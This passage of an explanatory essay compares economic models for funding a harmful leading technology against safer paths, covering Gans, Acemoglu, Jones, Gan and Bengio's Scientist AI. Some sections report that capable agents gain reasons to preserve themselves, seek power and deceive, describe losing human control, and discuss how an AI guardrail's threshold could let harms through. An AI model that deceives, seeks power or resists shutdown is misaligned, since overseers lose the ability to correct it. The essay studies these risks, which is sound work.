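B now has an obvious advantage, and Gans proves that the planner assigns it more than half of the researchers. With δ = 1.2, the country gets 0.35 if neither path advances again, since it has stopped using A. It gets 0.85 if only B advances, 0.56 if only A does and 0.98 if both do. A further step on B alone therefore adds 0.50, compared with 0.21 for one on A alone. The planner does best with about 93% of the researchers on B and 7% on A.

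The planner keeps some researchers on A because some sectors get very little from B, however good it becomes. A sector at position 0.1 gets only a tenth of B's quality. If B has two steps, its expected net worth is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, and this sector gets 0.17 from it. A harmful A with two steps would give the same sector 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Even if B were known for certain to be harmless, the planner would keep about 5% of the researchers on A. The July version contains a similar example, in which one path is known to be harmful and the other safe.

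How much this matters depends on the research rule. Gans assumes that the first researcher on a neglected path is extremely productive, so any path with some possible use gets at least a few researchers. The 7% raises the country's expected total by about 2% compared with putting everyone on B. Gans notes that under a rule with weaker diminishing returns, h(s) = log(1 + s), the planner puts every researcher on the leading path even when neither path can do harm.

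### From "insurance" to "option value"

The July abstract refers to "subtle insurance motives", while the 2025 article's abstract refers to "a motive to double down on harmful technologies". Gans also changed the model between the two versions.

The most consequential change is what the sectors know when they choose a path in the second period. In July, they first find out whether each path is harmful. In January, they know only what use in the first period has revealed, and otherwise go by expected harm. Changing only this assumption in the January example, where A is known to be harmful and δ = 1.2, isolates its effect. The sectors then find out whether B is harmful before adopting it, so they leave a harmful one-step B unused instead of adopting it by mistake. At μ = 0.4, this raises B's value from 0.26 to 0.30 and lowers A's share of researchers from 91% to 77%. The threshold for favouring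 A moves from μ = 1/6 to μ = 1/5.

This change reverses the answer for the reactors. If the country must adopt B without knowing whether it is harmful, B is worth 4 on average, and A gets 80% of the researchers. If the country can find out first, B is worth 6 on average, more than the 5 from a harmful two-step A, and A's share drops to 32%. So the argument for doubling down depends heavily on how hard it is to test a fallback before relying on it. A supporter of diversification could accept Gans's whole model and still reject the conclusion for any technology that is easy to test in advance.

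Gans also changed the standard of comparison. In July, doubling down means putting more researchers on A than the market would. In the January propositions, the standard is whether A gets more than half. These can give different answers. When A is known to be harmful, δ = 1.2 and μ = 0.3, the planner puts 80% of researchers on A, which is a majority but less than the market's 88%. The planner puts more researchers on A than the market does only when μ is above about 0.37. So someone who reads "double down" in the 2025 article as a call for more research on A than private companies already fund would be wrong in some of the cases where A gets the majority.

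The new wording suits a risk-neutral planner better, and the July figures show the problem with the old word. Insurance should pay more when things go badly, but at δ = 1.2 a second step on A adds 0.5 if A turns out to be harmless and only 0.4 if it turns out to be harmful. Research on B is more like insurance, since a step on B adds 0.125 on average if A is harmless and 0.25 if A is harmful.

A second step on A gives the country an option, because it can then keep using a harmful A if nothing better is available.

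A planner who did dislike risk might have a further reason to double down in the January example. Once A has two steps, its value is a certain 0.40, because the country already knows about the harm. A one-step B at μ = 0.1 has a 90% chance of being worth 0.50 and a 10% chance of being worth −0.10. Its average of 0.44 is higher, but a sufficiently cautious planner would prefer the certain 0.40. Gans's results do not depend on this argument.

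### How much depends on the exact division

The country loses little by missing the planner's exact percentages. With A known to be harmful, δ = 1.2 and μ = 0.4, the best division puts 91% of the researchers on A and gives an expected total of 0.414. An even split gives 0.388, which is 6% less, and abandoning A gives 0.260, which is 37% less. At μ = 0.1, where the planner favours B, an even split lowers the expected total by less than 1% and abandoning A lowers it by about 10%.

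With these numbers, the model supports continuing research on a leading path that does harm much more strongly than it supports assigning nearly all researchers to it. People who want substantial research on more than one path can therefore accept much of this argument. The main disagreement is with those who would stop research on A as soon as its harm appeared.

The percentages also become less extreme if research is less likely to succeed. With h(s) = ½√s, so that even a full effort fails half the time, the planner's share on A is 43% at μ = 0.1 and 79% at μ = 0.4, compared with 35% and 91% before. The threshold stays at 1/6. Each sector can use only one path, so when both advance together, much of the work on the less valuable one is wasted. This happens less often when success is rare, so spreading researchers across both paths wastes less work.

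The model ends after the second period, which probably puts B at a disadvantage. If B advances and the economy starts to use it, the country finds out whether B is harmful. In a third period, researchers could use that knowledge and build on B if it had proved safe. A third period would help A too, since a third step would make even a harmful A worth 15 in the reactor example. But the country already knows how harmful A is and still has a lot to learn about B's harm.

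Gans offers no historical case of a country that deliberately improved a harmful technology until it was worth keeping. All his historical examples are about switching to an alternative or failing to switch. A government following the advice would also have to judge, before doing the research, that one more step would be enough. If it was wrong, it would have put its researchers to work on a technology it still had to switch off.

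The planner's test also does not depend on who gains and who loses. A harmful reactor design with two steps passes because its users gain 20 and the people downwind lose 15. The second step adds 10 to the users' gain and does not change the loss downwind. The planner counts a net gain of 5 whether or not anyone compensates the people downwind.

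## The case for funding safer designs and safety research

Many economists and AI researchers would rather spend research money on reducing harm than on outweighing it. One way is to develop a less harmful technology. Another is safety research on the technology already in use, which lowers μ, the chance that the technology is harmful, or δ, the harm it does if it is. Supporters of this view don't value balance for its own sake, and some would move every researcher to the safer path.

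### Subsidies for clean research

The best-known model of this kind is about fossil fuels. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, describe an economy that makes its goods from a dirty input and a clean one. Scientists choose which of the two to improve, and each innovation builds on earlier ones in the same sector. "Directed technical change" is the economists' term for the way profits steer that choice. A scientist compares the expected profit from clean research, Π_c, with the expected profit from dirty research, Π_d:

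Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1 − α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (Q_c / Q_d)

Here η is the chance that research succeeds, p the price of the input, L the number of workers who produce it, Q the quality its technology has already reached, and α the weight of machines, as opposed to labour, in production. Dirty technology starts with higher quality and a larger workforce, and both attract scientists. The clean input is scarcer and therefore more expensive, which attracts scientists to clean technology, but this effect is weak if buyers can easily swap one input for the other. Without any policy, every scientist works on dirty technology, its lead over clean technology grows, and the economy eventually damages the environment beyond recovery.

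A subsidy for clean research reverses this. While it lasts, only clean technology improves, and once clean technology has roughly caught up, scientists keep working on it without the subsidy. Suppose dirty technology is twice as good as clean, and research improves whichever one scientists choose by 2% a year. Clean technology then takes 35 years to catch up. If the government waits ten years before starting the subsidy, dirty technology will be 2.4 times as good, and the subsidy will have to last 45 years instead of 35.

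Whether a temporary subsidy can prevent disaster depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty inputs. At an elasticity of 3, a 1% fall in the relative price of the clean input raises its relative use by 3%. A temporary subsidy can work only if the elasticity is at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 if α is a third, and the environment starts in good enough condition. Below that elasticity, the government has to intervene permanently. Dirty production keeps growing even after every scientist has stopped working on dirty technology, because better clean technology makes the whole economy more productive, including the parts that supply the dirty sector. If the two inputs are complements, so that using more of one raises demand for the other, only an end to economic growth prevents disaster.

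In Acemoglu and colleagues' simulations, the best policy at an elasticity of 10 moves all research to clean technology immediately, and the clean sector supplies 90% of inputs within 30 years. A ten-year delay can reduce welfare as much as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption. At an elasticity of 3, the timing of the switch depends on how much weight the government gives to the future. A government with a discount rate of 0.1% a year switches immediately, while one with a rate of 1.5% waits about 50 years. The best policy combines the subsidy with a carbon tax. In one case, a government that used only the tax would have to start with one 40 times higher.

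Gans's planner is much more reluctant to abandon the harmful path. Even when B is certainly harmless and δ = 1.2, the planner leaves 20% of the researchers on A. One reason is crowding, which Acemoglu and colleagues leave out by giving each scientist a separate machine to improve. A more important reason is that a second step along A leaves the harm unchanged in Gans's model, whereas in the climate model better dirty machines lead to more dirty production and therefore more pollution.

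Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that everyone can tell which technology is clean. This is reasonable for coal and solar power, but a much stronger assumption for a technology that nobody has used yet.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader version of the idea, called differential technological development, in which society speeds up technologies that reduce risk and slows down those that increase it. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into advice for governments, philanthropists and companies that fund research, and identified synthetic biology and AI as the most promising areas to apply it.

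Besides clean substitutes, a funder can bring forward safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, or defensive technologies, which protect people from it. Solar power is a substitute for coal, a containment building makes a reactor safer, and a vaccine defends against a virus that someone might engineer. The aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive, which can help even if they all arrive eventually. If a risky technology is due in year five and its safeguard in year eight, society is exposed for three years. Moving the safeguard to year four removes that exposure without stopping the risky technology.

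The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), sets two conditions. Someone has to foresee or identify a technology's effects, and someone has to be able to change when the technology arrives. The paper concludes that both are "sometimes viable", a modest claim for a principle that would decide where research money goes. The first condition is harder to meet for AI because researchers disagree about which designs are dangerous.

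### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a safer path in AI comes from a team led by the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger comes from combining great ability with agency, which means acting to pursue goals. Developers don't know how to specify an agent's goals safely, and almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power. Bengio's team proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI.

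Scientist AI would combine a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a new drug will lower blood pressure, it would weigh the theories that fit the evidence and might answer "70%". Training would reward it for getting probabilities right and never for bringing about an outcome.

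A predictor might still influence the world through its predictions, as when a confident election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect, which would remove any incentive to steer events. They also expect it to become safer with more computing power, because more computation brings it closer to the single best solution to its training problem. By contrast, they cite experiments in which existing models trained with more computing power were more prone to deception.

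Scientist AI has three proposed uses. It could help human scientists, help researchers design more powerful AI safely, and serve as a guardrail that checks what other companies' agents propose to do. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), the guardrail would estimate the probability that an action is harmful and block it if the estimate exceeded a set threshold.

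Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system. It began with about 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) lists the donors as the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. LawZero later announced a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025) and a donation of computing resources from the chip maker Nvidia (LawZero, 2026).

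The argument in the 2025 proposal used no equations. The team added a mathematical framework in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this framework as a formal safety case for a system that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own.

### Making the leading path less harmful

Safety research on A leaves the country with the technology it already uses. The value of this research depends on how far A has advanced. The table applies Gans's formula, ½(Q − δ), to a harmful A with Δ = 1, and shows a value of zero where the country would switch A off.

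| Harm (δ) | Value of a harmful A after one step | Value of a harmful A after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Suppose A has advanced one step and its harm δ is 1.8. A second step alone adds 0.1 to A's value. Safety research that cuts δ to 1.2 adds nothing alone, because the harm still exceeds the benefit of 1 and the country leaves A switched off. The two together add 0.4, so the case for safety research and the case for doubling down are less opposed than they look. Safety research alone makes a one-step A worth using only if it brings δ below 1.

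Lowering μ has no such threshold. If the country finds out whether a one-step A is harmful before using it, A is worth ½(1 − μ) on average. Cutting μ from 0.4 to 0.2 then raises A's average value from 0.3 to 0.4, however large δ is. But the work to lower μ has to be done before A turns out to be harmful, because after that safety researchers can only reduce the harm.

Successful safety research on A also changes where the remaining researchers should go. Suppose A has one step and has proved harmful, B has none, δ is 1.8 for both and B has a 0.4 chance of being harmful. With h(s) = √s, Gans's formulas put 13% of the researchers on A. If safety research cuts A's harm to 1.2 and does nothing for B, the figure rises to 99%. (This leaves out the cost of the safety research.) Funding safety research as an alternative to doubling down could therefore make doubling down the better policy. This might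 be a good outcome, since A would now do less harm, but it would leave the country with almost no research on a fallback.

### How much to spend

The economist Charles Jones has estimated how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway (a separate 2024 paper asks whether they should). In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

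s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so the multiple is roughly 180. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income.

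The full model gives a much larger figure. Jones's baseline has a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Over ten years this adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Including one the same size as the present generation would raise the share to 29.5%.

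People already accept large costs to avoid risks of this size. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when faced with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

The estimate depends heavily on how effective the spending is. If a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share falls from 15.8% to 7.2%. The best share is zero if spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline, or if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

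*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, calculates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk of doom, even if that risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, believes. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk entirely, so it gives the most a government should pay for a complete solution. It doesn't show that money could buy such a solution, or that another billion dollars of research would bring one closer.

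For the same reason, Jones's percentages are poor targets for a research budget. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, and nobody has evidence about what safety research on that scale would achieve. But Jones does show that a small chance of success can justify spending a great deal, even for a government that doesn't care about the distant future.

### Dividing an AI company's computing power

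AI safety researchers need compute, the processing power of a company's chips, as well as money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models where that compute should come from. It considers a company that starts with 50% of its compute on research to make its models more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. With this split, the company takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts in general.

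The danger is that people permanently lose control of the AI. It rises with capability, and part of it accumulates with every month the company spends at a given level. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. If S is the stock of knowledge, the remaining danger is e^(−S) times what it would otherwise be. The rate at which S grows is proportional to

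½ + ½ √(safety share / 5%).

The first half represents lessons that need no dedicated compute, such as those from watching models in use. The second half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and tripling it to 15% by a little over a third.

Gan takes the main risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance to 40%.

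Suppose customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the company holds its safety share constant, this sacrifice allows a share of 14.8% and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the same sacrifice early cuts it to 51%. Under this plan, the company starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and returns to 5% about halfway up the climb in capability. This works better because knowledge gained early reduces the risk in every later month, and because customers lose less by giving up compute while the models are still relatively weak.

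| Services customers give up | Chance of catastrophe if only customers supply the extra compute | Chance of catastrophe if capability research may supply some too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 50.1–51.0% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 28.2–33.9% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 14.5–21.1% |

The lower figure in each range applies if customers cannot use the compute freed when capability research is finished. They then lose little from a delay, so the company can slow that research down.

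Slowing capability research as well makes little difference when the company's sacrifice is small, but a lot when it is large, because by then little more compute can be taken from serving customers. It also matters how much of the company's compute capability research uses to begin with. If the share is above about 64%, slowing that research is the better source of safety compute even for a small sacrifice. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so the true research share could be below 64%. Still, it suggests that a company on the leading path should take some of the extra safety compute from capability research rather than double down on that research.

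AI companies actually devote only a small share of their resources to safety. Anthropic roughly estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to one safety problem over four years. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, requires internal safety teams and outside audits but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

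Gan says the probabilities follow from someone else's risk judgments. The front-loaded plan cuts an initial risk of 25% to 14%, so a different starting risk doesn't change the basic advice. Gan's assumption about when the danger ends is more worrying. In the main case, Gan treats the danger as over once the AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because an AI still under control would help to align its successors. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant rule with the 11.5% sacrifice leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

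### Evidence that safety research works

Jones and Gan both have to assume how productive safety research is. The direct evidence is much better for everyday harms than for catastrophes.

The most successful example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. It began as a safety technique. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, judge it reasonably effective at stopping chatbots from giving offensive or insensitive replies. They say its main limitation is that, as models improve, people find it harder to judge answers they do not fully understand. Researchers have tried using other AI systems as judges, or having two systems debate in front of a human, but in 2024 the debate method was too undeveloped for commercial products.

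Human feedback has clearly reduced the harm done by ordinary chatbots, which researchers can measure by counting offensive replies before and after training. Nobody has measured how much it, or any other method, has reduced the chance of losing control of a much more capable system, because researchers can't observe the probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If the danger grows with capability, as Gan assumes, safety research also has to keep improving just to stop the risk from rising.

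Delaney and colleagues also sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 were about interpreting what happens inside a model, and only two were about systems that are safe by design, the category closest to Scientist AI. The count is now more than two years old and leaves out unpublished work, but it fits the companies' incentives, because a company with a successful product has more reason to improve it than to design a replacement.

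### Choosing the wrong safer path

To fund the safer path, a government has to know which path is safer. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs, turned out to do a harm of their own. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) accepts that governments have often failed when they tried to pick winning technologies. He proposes that they correct for measurable harms, such as carbon emissions, and let companies and scientists find the best way to avoid them, so that officials don't need to know which technology will succeed. But he adds that it is harder to judge objectively whether an untried approach would do better. This difficulty applies to Scientist AI, which is untried.

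Gans's model gives an idea of how much a planner can lose by misjudging a research path. Suppose A has proved harmful, with δ = 1.2, and the planner believes that B has a 0.1 chance of being harmful when the true figure is 0.4. The planner puts 35% of the researchers on A instead of 91%, and the country's expected total is about 10% lower than it could be. The opposite mistake, treating a promising B as a doubtful one, lowers the total by about 8%. A planner who ignores a safer path for fear of misjudging it therefore runs a risk similar to that of backing the wrong path.

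Bengio and colleagues would reply that B is designed to have no goals, so it lacks the usual reasons to deceive people or resist being switched off. Their argument is weakest in the step from theory to practice. They expect the system to approach the ideal solution as computing power grows, which means that any real version will only approximate it. However, researchers can compare a predictor's probabilities with what happens before anyone relies on it. In the reactor example, the chance to test B first was enough to make the planner favour it. Poor forecasts would be an early warning, though a system that forecast well could still have hidden goals.

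### A safer path that nobody uses

Even if Scientist AI is safe, companies may keep building agents, because an agent can do a job while a predictor can only advise the person doing it. These companies can also have far more money than LawZero. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. LawZero started with $30 million, about half a day of that spending. Spread over 18 months, it came to about a thousandth of Anthropic's rate of spending. Under the square-root rule, which is generous to small programmes, a programme with a thousandth of the research effort has a 3% chance of achieving the next step.

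Supporters of directed technical change would say that this is why the safer path needs a subsidy soon, before the gap grows. But a temporary subsidy works only if the two technologies are close substitutes. A predictor may be as good as an agent for a scientist who wants a hypothesis to test, but it is a poor substitute for an agent if a company wants software to handle its customers' refunds.

Bengio and colleagues' main answer to this problem is to use Scientist AI as a guardrail. If companies insist on building agents, Scientist AI can check what the agents do, so it doesn't have to compete with them. In the portfolio, it then counts as safety research on A rather than as a rival to A.

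How well the guardrail works depends on where its owner sets the threshold. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions that each carry a risk just below that. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 63%. A much lower threshold would also block many harmless actions, which would tempt companies to switch the guardrail off.

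The guardrail also makes the two technologies complements, because a reliable check makes agents more attractive and companies will use more of them. If the check halves the harm per task but the number of tasks triples, total harm rises by half. Whether this is acceptable depends on what society gains from the extra tasks. Gans makes the same comparison of benefit and harm for doubling down.

### Safety research that makes the technology more powerful

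Training chatbots on human feedback made them less offensive and also much more useful. Delaney and colleagues conclude that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capability research. Critics can therefore argue that some safety funding speeds up the technology it is supposed to make safe.

How bad it is for safety research to also advance capability depends on whether harm grows with capability. In Gans's model it does not, so a safety project that also advances A is better than one that doesn't. With Δ = 1, advancing a harmful A from one step to two while cutting its harm from 1.8 to 1.2 raises its value from zero to 0.4. If the second step instead raised the harm by more than the safety work reduced it, the project could leave society worse off than no project.

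In Gan's model the danger does grow with capability, and the result is still mixed. When safety work also advances capability, the company finishes sooner and customers lose less. A regulator who knew this would use the savings for more safety research, but the regulator may not know. Gan tests rules that a regulator has to fix before finding out how safety research works. In the versions of the model where safety work does not advance capability, the best such rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with the 11.5% sacrifice. Across all versions, the worst shortfall is 5.9 points if customers can use the freed compute. Finding out whether safety work advances capability would eliminate this shortfall, while finding out whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce it.

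A public funder can avoid part of the problem by choosing work that companies have little commercial reason to do. Delaney and colleagues name three areas they expected companies to keep neglecting: deliberately building small models that misbehave so that researchers can study them, understanding the risks when many AI systems interact, and designing systems that are safe from the start. Funding these areas is less likely to pay for research that a company would have done anyway. It is also less likely to produce another safety technique like training on human feedback, which companies adopted on a huge scale because it made their products better.

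## The case for holding back until harms are known

A government that cannot tell which research path is safer can still decide how quickly the economy comes to rely on any of them. Some economists and AI researchers think this pace matters more than how society divides its research money. If a technology proves harmful, a country that has tried it in a few places can easily give it up, whichever path it came from, but a country that has rebuilt its economy around the technology may be unable to. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute applied this thinking to AI. It asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules.

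Holding back can mean slowing research or slowing adoption. The letter was about research, while most of the economics literature is about adoption. A country could in principle continue research at full speed while waiting to use the results.

### Why a faster technology may call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy that can replace a safe old technology, sector by sector, with a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage they do grows in proportion to the technology's quality. As years pass without a disaster, a planner becomes more confident that none will occur.

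A sector should use the new technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being caught by the disaster:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are what the sector would produce this year with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are the rates at which the two technologies improve. μ is the chance that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The damage is d times the sector's output. The planner discounts future years at rate ρ, so dividing a yearly amount that grows forever at rate g by ρ − g gives its present value.

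In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the two technologies start out equally good, the old one improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. The initial chance of disaster is 20%, and a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. With these values, the formula gives the share of sectors that should be using the new technology.

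| Year | Remaining chance of disaster | Share using it if it improves by 2.6% a year | Share using it if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology is adopted earlier, because it soon outperforms the old one, but it then spreads more slowly. At a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows by 3.8%, its present value is 500. A short delay also matters less when most of the technology's value lies in the distant future. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero. The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from the irreversible damage.

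The long waits depend on three assumptions that favour waiting. One is that the new technology starts no better than the old one, so waiting loses nothing at first. Another is that damage in a sector that cannot switch back continues for ever, because nobody finds a way to reduce it. The third is that the damage is at least as large as the new technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the damage is smaller, adoption should still be gradual, but a technology that improves faster should spread faster.

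Damage that grows with quality also removes the case for concentrating research on one technology. If a harmful reactor design does damage worth 1.5 times its output, one step of research is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and two steps are worth 20 − 30 = −10. Another round of research makes the country worse off if it cannot stop using the design.

### Keeping the riskiest sectors out

Companies in this model adopt too early because they count only the damage they bear themselves. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-written disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

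Suppose that a disaster would do damage worth five times output in social media and twice output in accounting, but that social media companies would bear damage worth only 1.2 times their output and accounting firms 1.8 times theirs. Social media companies would then adopt the technology first, although they should adopt it last. A single tax on all users would delay adoption in both industries but could not reverse the order, because accounting firms would still have more to lose.

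Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a "regulatory sandbox". The term usually means a supervised trial, but they use it for a rule that lets sectors with low potential damage adopt the technology freely and bars the rest until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than leaving companies alone whenever companies bear less than the full damage. The proof doesn't identify the right damage threshold or date, so regulators still have to find them. Regulators need to know roughly which sectors could do the most damage, but not how likely a disaster is in each. The European Union's AI Act relies on similar knowledge when it sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as policing and critical infrastructure.

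This suggests that a country can limit the harm from a leading research path by restricting where people use the technology, without moving researchers to other paths.

### Learning that requires use

With the technology that improves by 2.6% a year, no sector should adopt for the first 18 years or so. The chance of disaster still falls from 20% to about 9% over that time, because in this model warning signs would appear at the same rate however few sectors used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. If harm shows up only in use, the country would gain nothing by waiting, because the chance of disaster would still be 20% after 18 years.

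Gans makes that opposite assumption in his model of research on two paths. His updating rule, μ̃ = μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + 1 − μ], can be illustrated with 100 technologies, of which 40 are harmful. If half the economy uses each one (I = 0.5), 20 of the harmful ones show harm. The other 20 are among the 80 that have shown no harm, so each of those 80 has a one-in-four chance of being harmful.

Splitting adoption between two paths therefore leaves both partly untested. Suppose that reactor designs A and B each stand at one step, and that after a trial period the country must commit to one of them or to neither. If everyone uses A during the trial, A has a 60% chance of proving harmless, in which case it is worth 10. Otherwise the country switches to an untested B, worth 4 on average, so the overall average is 7.6. If half the country uses each design, there is a 96% chance that at least one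 shows no harm. But that design still has a one-in-four chance of being harmful and is worth 6.25 on average, so the overall average is 6.0. Splitting adoption tests the fallback more thoroughly but the leading path less thoroughly.

This result depends on the assumption that the chance of harm showing up equals the share of the economy that uses the design. If using a harmful reactor in a tenth of the country were almost certain to reveal the harm, the country could test both designs and lose very little.

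### Learning in the laboratory

In an earlier paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), Gans examined the two ways of learning about harm and called Acemoglu and Lensman's kind "lab learning". If a technology is harmful, the laboratory finds evidence of it with probability λ (a different λ from the one above), whether or not anyone has adopted it. The earlier updating rule applies, with λ in place of I. A laboratory that would catch half of all harmful technologies is therefore as informative as use in half the economy, and nobody has to suffer the harm.

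The paper's model has two periods and one technology. The table applies it to a reactor design that brings a benefit of 10 and, if harmful, does harm of 15. The table gives the share of the economy that should use the design in the first period, assuming that both periods count equally and that the laboratory would catch half of all harmful designs.

| Chance of harm (μ) | No way to learn | Learning by using, adoption reversible | Learning by using, adoption irreversible | Lab learning, adoption irreversible |
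|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At μ = 0.7, the expected harm is 10.5, so using the design loses 0.5 on average in the first period. But if the country can reverse its decision, full use reveals whether the design is harmful, and there is a 30% chance that it is safe and will bring 10 in the second period. That chance adds 3 on average, so trying the design is worth 2.5 over the two periods. Gans's case for accelerating the adoption of AI depends on this kind of gain.

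If adoption is irreversible, learning by using makes an optimistic planner adopt less and a pessimistic one adopt more. With nothing to learn, the planner would adopt everywhere at a level of doubt of μ = 0.6 and nowhere at μ = 0.7. When use reveals whether the technology is harmful, the planner keeps it out of a third of the economy at μ = 0.6 and puts 43% of the economy at risk at μ = 0.7. With lab learning, the planner waits for the laboratory's results in both cases.

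All four assumptions lead to immediate adoption at μ = 0.4. Acemoglu and Lensman instead find decades of waiting, partly because the country in their model has a good old technology to use in the meantime, while the country in Gans's model has nothing. The case for holding back a new technology is stronger if people can manage well without it.

Learning in the lab can also favour the path that gets more research. Gans extends his two-path model so that the chance of discovering a path's harm is proportional to the share of researchers working on it. If a tenth of them work on B and find no harm, the probability that B is harmful falls only from 0.4 to 0.375. A country that concentrates its research on A would still know little about B, even if it could learn about a technology without adopting it.

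Which assumption is right probably depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratories work well for medicines and for the safety of physical products, where a test resembles actual use. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A school trial might show that AI demotivates pupils by making homework pointless, but miss the benefits that come once teachers change their methods. A trial of a new social media algorithm might find nothing wrong, because the harm appears only when everyone's friends are using it too. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, adds job losses to the harms that are hard to assess before release.

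These harms do not include a permanent loss of human control over AI. If that is the main danger, using AI is a poor way to learn about it, because the country may be unable to act on what it learns.

### What tests before release can find

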